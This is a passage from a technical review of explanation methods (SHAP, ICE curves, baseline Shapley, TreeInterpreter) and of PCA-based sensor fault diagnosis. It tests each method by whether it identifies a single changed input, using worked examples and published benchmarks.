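| *a*, from 0 to 1 | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| *a*, from 0 to −1 | −4, 0 | −6, 0 | 1, 0 |
| *b*, from 0 to 1 | 0, 1 | −2, 1 | −2, 1 |
| *b*, from 0 to −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |

In the last two columns, SHAP ranks *a* first in every trial. The ICE spread also gave the same answer every time, and top-1 accuracy is again 50%. When *b* changes to 1, the output is 1 and the background average is 2 in both columns, so SHAP divides a shortfall of 1 from that average among the inputs, while the operator is looking for the cause of an excess of 1.

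An offset can also hide the changed input itself. In *f* = 3*a*² + *b*, changing *a* from 0 to about 0.82 raises the output by 2, to the background average. This leaves no gap for SHAP to divide between the inputs, and both score zero.

SHAP is most likely to miss the cause when the fault is small. The offsets of the unchanged inputs are the same in every trial, so a large deviation can exceed them when a small one cannot. In the second column, *b* would have to change by more than 2 to outrank *a*, but it can move only 1 in either direction from the reference. A test that uses only large changes will therefore tend to overstate how well SHAP handles small ones.

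### Interactions and centred designs

Interactions add another term to the scores. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) show in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that an input's SHAP score is its separate effect plus half of each two-way interaction term it belongs to, a third of each three-way term, and so on. These parts can cancel, as in their example *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, where the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3. At the point (1, −0.7), the separate effect of *x*₁ contributes 0.4 and its share of the interaction contributes −0.4, so its score is zero.

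Hiabu and colleagues use the example to show that SHAP can give zero to an input that matters, but it also works as a one-variable test. If the reference setting is (0, −0.7) and *x*₁ changes to 1, the output falls from −0.7 to −1.1. Although only *x*₁ changed, SHAP gives it a score of zero and gives −1.7 to *x*₂. This can also happen when the inputs are uncorrelated, in which case the score of *x*₁ is zero at (1, −1).

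The reference value of *x*₂ in this trial is well below its background mean. If the reference were at the mean of both inputs and the inputs were independent, the product term would cause no error, because it averages to zero whenever either input is at its reference value. That is why SHAP passed all four trials of 4*a* + *b* − 4*ab*. By the same argument, SHAP with independent inputs centred on the reference attributes the whole deviation to the changed input in any model made of constants, single inputs and products of different inputs.

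A designed experiment can come close to these conditions. Background data drawn evenly from the moulding experiment's centred design would remove the offsets due to straight-line effects and simple products. Curved effects would still leave offsets, but they would be small compared with the changes in the trials. If the 64 factorial combinations change each setting by 1 unit, the trials that change one setting at a time change it by 2.83 units, which is 8 when squared. The average square over all 77 combinations is (64 × 1 + 2 × 8)/77, or about 1.04. A setting with the effect *x*² would therefore have an offset of −1.04 when unchanged and a score of about 7 when changed. On the three-value grid above, the same effect has an offset of −0.67 and a score of only 0.33.

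A factory that trains its model on ordinary production data lacks this protection. If the machine ran hot for half the year, the background data will have a high average melt temperature, and SHAP will give melt temperature a nonzero score for every part made at the correct temperature, because that temperature is below the average.

### Choosing the background

Other researchers have reached the same conclusion about background data without using one-variable tests. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes a simple linear model whose SHAP scores change drastically when the background changes from all zeros to 100 points drawn evenly between 0 and 10. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explains one credit applicant's score against three backgrounds: all applicants, only those who defaulted, and only those who repaid. The inputs' importance differs among the three because each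 background corresponds to a different question about the applicant. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that analysts should choose the background to fit the comparison they want to make.

*RelShap* (2026) finds that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect, but it compares the training data with the full dataset and assumes that the two have similar distributions. Exchanging one sample for another from the same distribution should matter little. If that distribution is centred away from the reference setting, both samples will produce the same wrong offsets.

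*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) shows that data far from a patient can affect that patient's SHAP scores. It simulates three groups of patients, A, B and C, with 1,000, 5,000 and 5,000 members. Two measurements, *X*₁ and *X*₂, determine each patient's outcome. In the first dataset, the outcome is *X*₁ + 0.2*X*₂ for everyone. In the second, groups A and B keep this rule, but the outcome for group C is *X*₁ − 0.05*X*₁*X*₂. The paper then explains the prediction for a patient at (0, 0), the centre of group A, where the rule is the same in both datasets.

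In the first dataset, SHAP gave both inputs positive scores, and *X*₁ scored higher. In the second, the score of *X*₁ rose and that of *X*₂ became negative. The team got similar results with neural networks and with models that contained the exact formulas, so training errors cannot be the reason. Scores were steadier with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near an example, and with the team's own method, VARSHAP.

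Gajewski and colleagues call this an inherent flaw in SHAP, and it is one if the scores are supposed to describe the model's behaviour near the patient. But SHAP measures from a background average that includes group C, so the scores should change when the outputs for group C do. Either way, an operator could see a part's SHAP ranking change after a model is retrained on new data from distant settings, even if the model's predictions for that part and for the reference setting stay the same.

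The experiment has no changed input, so it cannot show which method would pass a one-variable test. VARSHAP would fail many such tests. It perturbs the inputs slightly around the example and scores each one by how much the output's variance falls when that input is held fixed. Gajewski and colleagues show that in a linear model with independent perturbations, the size of this score is the square of the input's coefficient times the variance of its perturbation. They set that variance from the training data, so the input's current value has no effect on the score. For *f* = 4*a* + *b* with equal perturbations, *a* scores 16 times as much as *b* in every trial. VARSHAP is steadier than SHAP here because its score, like the ICE spread, does not depend on the input's current value.

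### Two methods that cannot fail

The offsets disappear for any model if the background is the reference setting itself. SHAP then becomes baseline Shapley, with the reference setting *r* as its fixed point:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,r_{D\setminus S})$$

In a one-variable trial, every input except *j* already has its reference value, so replacing it with the reference value does nothing. *v*(*S*) equals *f*(*x*) if *S* contains *j*, and *f*(*r*) if it does not. In every order of joining, the output changes only when *j* joins, and it changes by the whole deviation. The average over all orders is therefore

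$$\phi_j=f(x)-f(r)=\Delta,\qquad \phi_k=0\ \text{ for } k\neq j$$

The proof holds for any model, whatever its curvature or interactions. Sampling only some of the orders doesn't change the result either, because every order gives the same one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, recommend using this property on purpose. To explain a refused loan only through things the applicant can change, an analyst can set the baseline age to the applicant's own, which gives age a score of zero.

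A simpler method gives the same scores in these trials. The reset difference of an input is the output minus the output after that one input is put back to its reference value:

$$R_j=f(x)-f(r_j,\,x_{D\setminus\{j\}})=c_j(x_j)-c_j(r_j)$$

Resetting the changed input restores the reference setting, so the difference is the whole deviation. Resetting any other input changes nothing, so the difference is zero.

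The reset difference is the gap between two points on the ICE curve, as the right-hand side shows. Goldstein and colleagues proposed a centred version of their plot, which subtracts the curve's value at a chosen point. If that point is the reference value, the height of the centred curve at the current value is the reset difference. In the trial of 3*a*² + *b* where *b* changes to 1, the reset differences are 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*, which correctly identifies *b*, whereas SHAP with the centred background failed. The moulding team's ICE curves therefore contained the right answer for every one-variable trial, but taking the standard deviation discarded it. For six settings, computing the reset differences takes only seven runs of the model.

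Both methods pass this test by construction, so passing is not evidence that either method is good at finding causes. An operator could find the changed input without a model by checking which of the six settings differs from its reference value. A failure would only reveal a programming error, so the test is useful for checking the software.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, describe a broader version of this problem. They compared three attribution methods on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each test altered words according to a method's scores and recorded how the model's prediction changed. The method that works by deleting words did best when the test deleted words, and the method that averages over likely alternatives did best when the test replaced words with likely alternatives. The third method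 lost all four of these comparisons, but came first when the team changed the test to use blank padding, as that method does. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure how similar a method is to the test. A one-variable test has a better reference answer, because it comes from the experimenter's own change and not from another scoring method. But resetting an input exactly reverses that change, so the objection applies fully to the reset difference.

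Passing one-variable tests also cannot show which of several passing methods to use. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the example, then multiplies each input's result by that input's distance from the baseline. With the reference as baseline, unchanged inputs get zero, so it also passes every one-variable test on a smooth model. Sundararajan and Najmi compare it with baseline Shapley on the function (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an example at (5, 1). The output is 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, and baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. The reset differences are 215 and 91, which do not sum to the output. All three methods would pass every one-variable test of this function, but they disagree once both inputs change.

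The guarantee also depends on using the right reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that baseline Shapley is highly sensitive to the baseline and that tabular data rarely have a neutral one. In a one-variable test the experimenter knows the reference, and it does not need to be neutral. With a wrong reference the offsets return. If the analyst of 4*a* + *b* uses 0.5 as the reference value of *a* when the true value is 0, baseline Shapley gives −2 to *a* and 1 to *b* when *b* changes to 1, just as SHAP did with the off-centre background. *AttributionLab* (2023) found this sensitivity in tests on synthetic images. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when the baseline was black, a common default.

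SHAP with a spread of background data can fail the test, so a pass shows that the offsets were small compared with the deviations in that test. This result depends on the combination of model, background and reference setting, and may not hold for another factory's data.

### The ICE spread as a measure of leverage

The ICE spread for a setting does not depend on that setting's current value. This makes it fail one-variable tests, but it is an advantage when an operator wants to know which setting can change the output most, because the answer should not depend on that setting's current value. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) also treats sensitivity analysis and the attribution of a single prediction as separate tasks.

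SHAP is a poor measure of leverage. At the reference setting of *f* = 4*a* + *b*, with the centred background, it gives both inputs a score of zero, although *a* can move the output by 4 in either direction. The ICE spreads, 3.27 for *a* and 0.82 for *b*, correctly show that *a* has four times the leverage of *b*. Günther and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine. A doctor sees that a heart-disease model gives a 43-year-old patient a negative SHAP score for age and a 53-year-old a score of zero, and infers that the younger patient's predicted risk would rise with age. This inference is safe only if the model is at least approximately additive for similar patients. In one of their examples, the SHAP scores rise with age, but the patient's predicted risk falls when age alone increases. They reveal the error by varying age and holding everything else fixed, as an ICE curve does.

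The range of the sweep must be chosen as carefully for leverage as the background is for SHAP. If *b* could vary from −5 to 5 in steps of 5, its spread would be 4.08 and it would outrank *a*. Each setting should therefore be swept over the range in which the operator can actually adjust it, which may be wider or narrower than its range in past data.

A large spread also does not guarantee that an input can correct a fault. In *f* = 3*a*² + *b*, suppose *b* has changed to 1 and the output is 1 too high. The ICE spread is 1.41 for *a* and 0.82 for *b*, so *a* has more leverage. But *a* is at the bottom of its curve, so moving it in either direction raises the output further. An operator can see this from the ICE curve, which is a good reason to look at the whole curve before adjusting the setting with the largest spread.

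## Database queries: three system settings

The moulding experiment had only 12 different one-variable trials. Five years earlier, Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with tens of thousands of trials in *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*. In cloud computing, a job that normally finishes quickly sometimes takes much longer, and an engineer wants to know why. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared two ways of explaining a random forest. TreeExplainer is a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. TreeInterpreter is a simpler method that Microsoft already used in Griffon, its system for diagnosing slow jobs. TreeInterpreter found the changed setting more often.

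### Every query under every combination

In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) describe the data. They wanted real data with known effects to test programs that infer cause and effect. They took 29,375 popular queries that people had written to search the data of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and got 11,252 to run on the database system PostgreSQL. They then ran each of these under every combination of three settings.

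IndexLevel controls how many indexes the database has. An index is a lookup structure that lets the database find rows without reading a whole table. MemoryLevel is the amount of working memory for intermediate results. PageCost is an estimate of how slow it is to read from the disk. The database uses this estimate to plan each query, including whether to use an index. Changing PageCost can therefore change the plan, but not the speed of the disk.

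These data suit a one-variable test better than the moulding data do, because every query has many pairs of runs that differ in a single setting, and the settings are unrelated to the kind of query. But Gentzel and colleagues marked any query that took more than 30 seconds as a failure, so the data lack the slowest runs, which would worry an engineer most.

The sources differ on the number of setting combinations. Gentzel and colleagues describe two values per setting, which gives 8 combinations per query and 90,016 in total. The web page for the released data, UMass KDL's *Evaluating Causal Discovery Algorithms with Software Systems* (2020), lists three values for IndexLevel and MemoryLevel and gives PageCost a range of 0 to 3. Sharma and colleagues repeat the figure of 90,016 but give all three settings a range of 0 to 2, and they count nearly 1.5 million rows. Five repetitions of 27 combinations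 per query would give about that many rows, so three values per setting is probably right.

The team sampled about 70,000 rows to keep computing times manageable, and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The forest had 200 trees, each at most 20 splits deep, and predicted the logarithm of the runtime. Besides the three settings, the data include up to ten characteristics of each query, such as its length and the number of tables it refers to. Sharma and colleagues do not report how accurate the forest was.

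### Two ways to score a path through a tree

A decision tree makes a prediction by asking a series of questions about the inputs, such as whether IndexLevel is above 0. The answers lead from the root of the tree down to a leaf, which holds the prediction. TreeInterpreter implements a method that Ando Saabas proposed in a 2014 blog post. It gives every node on the way a value too, which is the average outcome of the training examples that reached that node, as *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (2022) explains. At each split the value changes, and TreeInterpreter credits the change to the input that the split asks about:

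$$\phi_j=\sum_{t\,\in\,P_j(x)}\bigl[\text{value}(\text{next node after }t)-\text{value}(t)\bigr]$$

Here *P*_j(*x*) is the set of nodes that split on input *j* along the path of example *x*. For a forest, TreeInterpreter averages the scores over the trees.

TreeExplainer, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Explainable AI for Trees*, averages over all orders of adding the inputs, as SHAP always does. By default, the 2019 version estimated the output with some inputs absent by walking down the tree. At a split on a present input, it followed the branch that the actual value selected. At a split on an absent input, it followed both branches and averaged the results, weighted by how many training examples went each way. TreeInterpreter does the same calculation for only the order in which the inputs appear on the path.

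Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show the difference with two small trees in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Model A predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Its tree splits on fever first. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10 to the risk, and its tree splits on cough first. With all four combinations equally common, the average risk is 20 in model A and 25 in model B. A patient with both symptoms gets these scores:

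| Model | TreeInterpreter, fever | TreeInterpreter, cough | SHAP, fever | SHAP, cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fever splits first) | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| B (cough splits first) | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

In model A the two symptoms play identical roles, but TreeInterpreter gives cough twice the other symptom's score because cough splits last. Cough matters more in model B than in model A, yet its TreeInterpreter score falls from 40 to 25. SHAP rules this out through a property called consistency, which means that an input's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

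Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether consistency is worth the extra computing time. TreeExplainer took 3.44 seconds to explain one prediction, about 60 times as long as TreeInterpreter, which took 0.058 seconds.

### Recorded pairs and edited rows

In both tests, the team explained two predictions and subtracted the scores, which is how Griffon compares a slow job with a normal one. If *x* is the row before the change and *x*′ the row after it, each input gets the difference

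$$\delta_j=\phi_j(x')-\phi_j(x)$$

The method's answer is the input with the largest absolute difference. *x* corresponds to the reference setting in a one-variable test, so each trial has its own reference setting.

In the recorded-pairs test, *x* and *x*′ are two runs from the data that differ in one setting. The team describes the query characteristics within a group of comparable runs as "nearly constant" in one place and as the same in another. If small differences remained, some of these trials changed more than one input.

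The edited-rows test avoids this doubt. Each setting is coded 0, 1 or 2, and the team used the rule (*x*_j ± 1) mod 3 to change one setting at a time to each of its other two values. Every test row therefore supplies two trials per setting, or roughly 28,000 trials per setting across about 14,000 rows. The edited rows are also realistic, because Gentzel and colleagues had run every query under every combination of settings. In the moulding experiment, an ICE curve often passed through combinations that the machine had never run.

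The two tests are similar and differ mainly in which queries supply the trials. Neither uses the recorded runtimes for scoring, because SHAP and ICE both explain the forest's predictions.

| Test | Changed setting | Top-1, TreeInterpreter | Top-1, SHAP | Top-3, TreeInterpreter | Top-3, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pairs | IndexLevel | 68% | 85% | 91% | 94% |
| | PageCost | 82% | 46% | 99% | 84% |
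| | MemoryLevel | 79% | 62% | 98% | 86% |
| | Average | 76% | 64% | 96% | 88% |
| Edited rows | IndexLevel | 80% | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| | PageCost | 82% | 55% | 96% | 83% |
| | MemoryLevel | 83% | 46% | 97% | 84% |
| | Average | 82% | 61% | 97% | 86% |

A method that always ranked the same setting first would average 33% in the top-1 columns, and SHAP and ICE both score far higher. The top-3 columns are less informative, because a method that always put the three settings at the top of the list, in any order, would score 100% regardless of which one had changed.

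When PageCost changed in the edited rows, SHAP ranked it outside the top three in 17% of trials. There are only two other settings, so in those trials SHAP must have ranked at least one characteristic of the query above PageCost, even though the query was the same in both rows.

Neither test seems to have excluded trials in which the prediction hardly changed. For example, extra memory does nothing for a query with small intermediate results, so a trial that adds memory to such a query has no right answer. Including these trials probably lowered both methods' accuracy, but it is less likely to explain the gap between them, since both were tested on the same trials.

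Sharma and colleagues also found that TreeInterpreter's scores vary more from input to input, and they take this to mean its rankings are more significant. Wide gaps between scores make a ranking less sensitive to small errors in them, but the ranking can still be wrong. In the earlier example, the ICE spreads were far apart, at 3.27 and 0.82, and the wrong input ranked first.

### A bias towards IndexLevel

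Sharma and colleagues explain the low top-1 figures by saying that SHAP "always prefers IndexLevel" over the other two settings. This cannot be literally true, because SHAP would then have scored 0% on PageCost and MemoryLevel, and its lowest score was 46%. SHAP was strongly biased toward IndexLevel, whereas the ICE spread in the moulding experiment gave the same answer every time.

High accuracy on IndexLevel does not prove a bias, since changes to IndexLevel may have the largest effect and so be the easiest to detect. But in the recorded pairs, TreeInterpreter did worst on IndexLevel, so those trials were not easy for every method. A table of which input SHAP ranked first in each failed trial would settle the matter, but the paper does not include one.

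### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

Subtracting the SHAP explanation before a change from the one after it solves one of SHAP's problems. In an additive model, an unchanged input has the same offset in both explanations, so the offset cancels. In the earlier trial of *f* = 3*a*² + *b*, where *b* changed to 1, SHAP gave *a* and *b* scores of −2 and 0 before the change and −2 and 1 after it. The differences are 0 and 1, so subtraction correctly identifies *b* as the input that changed.

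When the model is additive and its inputs are independent, the subtracted SHAP scores pass every trial that produces a deviation. In the database experiment, the settings are independent of each other and of the queries by design, so SHAP's errors there suggest that inputs interact in the forest. Such interactions are likely, since PageCost should have little effect on a query that has no index to use.

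A product of two inputs shows how an interaction can mislead. Let *f* = *ab*, and let the background values of *a* and *b* be independent, with means *m* and *n*. The average output is *mn* with both inputs absent, *an* with only *a* present, *mb* with only *b* present, and *ab* with both. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(a-m)(b+n),\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12(b-n)(a+m)$$

If *b* now rises by *d* and *a* stays the same, the scores change by

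$$\delta_a=\tfrac12(a-m)\,d,\qquad \delta_b=\tfrac12(a+m)\,d$$

The two changes add up to *ad*, the whole deviation, but part of it is attributed to *a*, which did not change. If *a* equals its background mean *m*, all of it is attributed to *b*. If *a* and *m* have opposite signs, |*a* − *m*| is larger than |*a* + *m*|, so the unchanged input ranks first. The background mean of *b* does not affect either change, so centring the background on the changed input does not help.

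In this function, *a* is the effect of raising *b* by one unit in the present example, and *m* is the average of that effect over the background data. SHAP identifies the wrong input when *a* and *m* have opposite signs, meaning that a change has the opposite of its usual effect in this example. The same is true of any model with two inputs if SHAP fills in absent values from background data.

Suppose that adding an index lowers the log runtime by 3 for three quarters of queries and raises it by 1 for the rest, so the average effect is −2. An engineer adds the index, and the log runtime of one query rises by 1. The table gives the change in each score, with the type of query as the other input.

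| Method | Type of query (unchanged) | Index (changed) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| TreeInterpreter, tree splits on query type first | 0 | 1 |
| TreeInterpreter, tree splits on index first | 3 | −2 |

SHAP attributes the slowdown to the type of query and even attributes a small improvement to the index. This is partly reasonable, because the index usually helps and the query is what makes this case unusual. But the query was the same before the slowdown, and the engineer could fix the problem by removing the index.

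This mechanism could explain some of SHAP's errors, including the trials in which SHAP ranked a characteristic of the query above the changed setting. Sharma and colleagues do not propose or test this explanation. One could test it by checking how often, in the failed trials, the change had moved the prediction in the unusual direction.

### Why the order of the splits may have helped TreeInterpreter

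TreeInterpreter's result in the table depends entirely on the order of the splits. Changing an input cannot affect the path above the first split on that input, so the scores from higher up cancel in the subtraction. If the tree splits on the changed input last, that input gets the whole deviation. If the tree splits on it first, TreeInterpreter can do worse than SHAP. In this example, SHAP's scores are the average of the two TreeInterpreter rows.

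In the database forest, the settings may well have come late in most paths. Trees are built from the top down, and each split uses the input that best separates the outcomes at that point. Runtime probably varies more between queries than it does for a single query under different settings, so the characteristics of the query would be near the root. If so, TreeInterpreter's tendency to give too much credit to low splits, which was a fault in the fever and cough example, would have been an advantage here.

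The accuracy figures only weakly support this idea. If it is right, TreeInterpreter should do worst on the setting that the trees split on highest up, presumably the one with the largest effect. If that is IndexLevel, the 68% accuracy in the recorded pairs fits, but in the edited rows TreeInterpreter did about equally well on all three settings. Measuring how deep each setting first appears in the trees would be a better check.

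On this account, TreeInterpreter's advantage would not carry over to a forest in which the settings split near the root. In a benchmark by Lundberg and colleagues with 21 metrics and three datasets, TreeExplainer did better overall than the Saabas method. They tested explanations of single predictions, not differences between explanations, so the two results are compatible. They also prove that the two methods agree for binary inputs in an infinite forest of fully grown trees with random splits, because every order of the inputs then appears equally often. A forest of 200 trees whose splits are chosen by usefulness is far from that limit.

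Consistency compares the scores of one input in two different models. A one-variable test keeps the model fixed and changes the input's value, so consistency does not imply any particular result, and the experiment is not evidence against it either.

### TreeExplainer's two treatments of absent inputs

TreeExplainer can handle absent inputs either by walking down the tree (the path-dependent treatment) or by filling them in from background data (the interventional treatment). Sharma and colleagues do not say which they used. It was probably the path-dependent treatment, because that was the default at the time and they quote the computational complexity that Lundberg and colleagues derived for it.

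The path-dependent scores depend on how the trees are built as well as on what they predict. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees with the same leaves, and therefore the same predictions, but an input that gets a positive score in one tree gets a negative score in the other. The interventional scores cannot differ in this way because they depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out. The path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it is fast, according to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026).

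No later study seems to have run a one-variable test on both treatments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two treatments give different scores whenever inputs are correlated. In the database experiment, the characteristics of a query are correlated, since a query with more joins usually refers to more tables, but the settings are not correlated with anything. The choice of treatment should therefore have had little effect on how SHAP ranked the three settings. It would matter more in a factory or data centre where operators tend to change several settings together.

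The interventional treatment also lets the user choose the background, which is useful for this task. SHAP's current documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random examples, but an engineer who wants to know why one run was slower than another can supply the normal run as the only background example and explain the slow run once, with no subtraction. TreeExplainer then computes baseline Shapley values with the normal run as the reference setting. In the index example, the index gets a score of 1 and the query type gets 0.

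## Industrial sensors: one faulty reading

Process engineers had the same problem long before SHAP. A chemical plant may have hundreds of sensors, and when an alarm combines all their readings, the operator can't tell which sensor set it off. In the early 1990s, engineers began using contribution plots, which split the alarm value among the sensors. In *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (2008; journal version 2009), Alcala and Qin proved that such a plot can rank the wrong sensor first no matter how large the fault is, and proposed a correction.

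The operator of a moulding machine knows what the melt temperature setting should be, but a sensor's correct reading changes with the process, so the engineer has to work it out from the other sensors.

### Monitoring by principal component analysis

Sensor readings in a plant tend to rise and fall together. If one of two thermometers in the same tank reads high and the other low, something is wrong, even if both readings are within their usual ranges.

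Principal component analysis (PCA) learns such patterns from data recorded while the plant ran normally. The engineer subtracts each sensor's average and usually also divides by its standard deviation. PCA then finds the direction in which the readings vary most, the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most after that, and so on. The engineer keeps the first few directions, called principal components, as a description of normal variation. If the columns of a matrix *P* hold these directions, the residual *e* is the part of a new set of readings *x* that they cannot reproduce:

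$$e=Mx,\qquad M=I-PP^{\top},\qquad \mathrm{SPE}=\sum_i e_i^2$$

The squared prediction error (SPE) is the squared length of the residual, and the system raises an alarm when the SPE exceeds a limit. The SPE is zero when every sensor is at its average, so if that is the reference setting, the deviation equals the SPE.

Many systems also monitor a second index, *T*², which measures how far the readings have moved along the retained components compared with their normal spread. A combined index is the sum of the two, each divided by its limit.

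### Contribution plots and smearing

The SPE is a sum with one term per sensor, so the obvious way to split it is to give each sensor its own term:

$$c_i=e_i^2$$

A contribution plot shows these values as bars, and the engineer starts with the tallest. The method is popular largely because it needs no records of earlier faults, which plants rarely have enough of.

The trouble is that a sensor's residual depends on all the readings. With *m*_ij as the entry of *M* in row *i* and column *j*,

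$$e_i=m_{ii}x_i+\sum_{k\neq i}m_{ik}x_k$$

A fault in one sensor changes the contributions of others, an effect engineers call smearing. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, trace it to PCA, which compresses the readings into a few components and then expands them again, so a wrong reading distorts the reproduced values of the other sensors. The effect tends to be strongest between sensors that were correlated in the normal data.

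Three sensors and one principal component are enough to produce a wrong answer. Let the component be *p* = (0.9, 0.4, 0.173), which has a length of 1 apart from rounding, so that

$$M=I-pp^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.190&-0.360&-0.156\\-0.360&0.840&-0.069\\-0.156&-0.069&0.970\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the first sensor reads 1 unit too high and the other two are at their averages, so *x* = (1, 0, 0). PCA reproduces these readings as 0.9 × *p*, or (0.81, 0.36, 0.156). Most of the fault looks like normal variation, because the first sensor dominates the component. But in normal operation the second sensor rises with the first, and here it has not. The residual is (0.19, −0.36, −0.156), and the contributions are 0.036, 0.130 and 0.024. The second sensor has the largest contribution, although its reading is average.

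A larger fault does not help. Doubling the fault doubles every residual and quadruples every contribution, so the ranking stays the same.

The example is somewhat extreme. It could arise if the three sensors share a unit, the first varies much more than the others, and the engineer does not divide each sensor's readings by their standard deviation. With that division, no sensor can have a weight above about 0.82 in the first component, and misdiagnosis is less likely but still possible. Suppose the first sensor has correlations of 0.8 and 0.3 with the second and third, which have a correlation of −0.2 with each other. A unit fault in the first sensor then gives contributions of 0.234, 0.245 and 0.005, so the second sensor again ranks first, by a small margin.

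### Reconstruction-based contributions

Alcala and Qin score a sensor by how much of the alarm it could account for by itself. They replace its reading with whatever value makes the SPE as small as possible, leave the other readings alone, and take the reduction in the SPE as the score. This is the reconstruction-based contribution (RBC), and for the SPE it has a simple formula:

$$r_i=\frac{e_i^2}{m_{ii}}$$

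The RBC is similar to the reset difference, but it uses the other sensors to choose the replacement value, so it does not need a known reference value.

In the example, putting the first sensor's reading back to 0 removes the whole SPE of 0.190. The best new value for the second sensor is 0.43, which agrees better with the high first reading but still leaves an SPE of 0.036. The second sensor's RBC is therefore 0.154, below the first sensor's 0.190, so the first sensor ranks first. The table gives the three sensors' scores, in order, for a unit fault in each.

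| Faulty sensor | Contributions | RBC |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.036, 0.130, 0.024 | 0.190, 0.154, 0.025 |
| Second | 0.130, 0.706, 0.005 | 0.682, 0.840, 0.005 |
| Third | 0.024, 0.005, 0.941 | 0.128, 0.006, 0.970 |

Contributions identify the faulty sensor in two of the three trials, and RBC identifies it in all three. But RBC does not remove smearing. When the second sensor is faulty, the first has an RBC of 0.682, far more than its contribution of 0.130. RBC guarantees only that the faulty sensor's score is at least as high as any other sensor's.

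The proof takes a few lines. Let *u*_i be column *i* of *M*. Because *M* is symmetric and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, each entry *m*_ij is the inner product of *u*_i and *u*_j, and *m*_ii is the squared length of *u*_i. If sensor *j* has a fault of size *f* and all other readings are at their averages, the residual of sensor *i* is *f* times *m*_ij. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the square of an inner product to the product of the two squared lengths, so

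$$r_i=f^2\,\frac{(u_i\cdot u_j)^2}{\lVert u_i\rVert^2}\;\le\;f^2\lVert u_j\rVert^2=r_j$$

Alcala and Qin derive the same inequality from the fact that a two-by-two block of *M* cannot have a negative determinant. Contributions are not divided by *m*_ii, so they give the right answer only if *m*_jj is at least as large in absolute value as every other entry in its column, which is not guaranteed.

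The result is intuitive because correcting the faulty sensor brings the SPE to zero, and no other correction can reduce it by more.

The proof assumes that every healthy sensor reads exactly its average value. In a real plant these readings vary, so the guarantee holds only approximately, and only for faults far larger than the normal variation.

### Ties when the residual has one dimension

The inequality allows ties, and in one situation every sensor ties. If the engineer keeps all principal components but one, the residual can point in only one direction, *q*, and *M* = *qq*ᵀ. Whatever the readings are, each sensor's RBC is then

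$$r_i=\frac{(q_i\,q^{\top}x)^2}{q_i^2}=(q^{\top}x)^2$$

The right-hand side does not depend on *i*. For example, suppose one flow meter measures the flow into a junction, two measure the flows out, and the only rule is that inflow equals total outflow. If the readings do not balance, adjusting any one of the three restores the balance, so the imbalance alone is not enough to identify the faulty meter.

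Alcala and Qin use this situation to show how contribution plots fail, but do not mention the tie. The contribution of sensor *i* is *q*_i² times a number that is the same for all sensors, so the sensor with the largest *q*_i always ranks first. The ICE spread in the moulding experiment had the same constant-answer failure. RBC does not name the wrong sensor here, but only because the tie prevents it from naming any. Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, prove the matching result for *T*² when the engineer keeps a single component. For the combined index, which covers all directions, Alcala and Qin prove a strict inequality, so a single large fault cannot produce a tie.

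### Faults of modest size

To see what happens when normal variation matters, Alcala and Qin simulated six sensors driven by three hidden variables, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They built a PCA model from 1,000 normal examples and then created 2,000 faults. Each time, they picked a sensor at random and added an error of between 0 and 5 to a normal reading. The SPE exceeded its limit in 78% of cases. For those detected faults, the faulty sensor ranked first at these rates:

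| Index used for the diagnosis | Contributions | RBC |
|---|---|---|
| SPE | 78% | 91% |
| *T*² | 47% | 58% |
| Combined | 95% | 98% |

Ranking the sensors in the same order every time would be right in 17% of cases. RBC did better than ordinary contributions on every index, but the choice of index mattered more, since ordinary contributions to the combined index did better than RBC on the SPE. The figures exclude undetected faults, which were presumably small and would have been the hardest to diagnose.

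Van den Kerkhof and colleagues asked whether engineers need PCA for this step. They simulated six sensors in a similar way, with fault sizes from 0.1 to 4 and 3,000 faulty examples of each size, and counted every example, including those that triggered no alarm. They compared contributions and RBC with picking the sensor whose standardised reading was furthest from its average.

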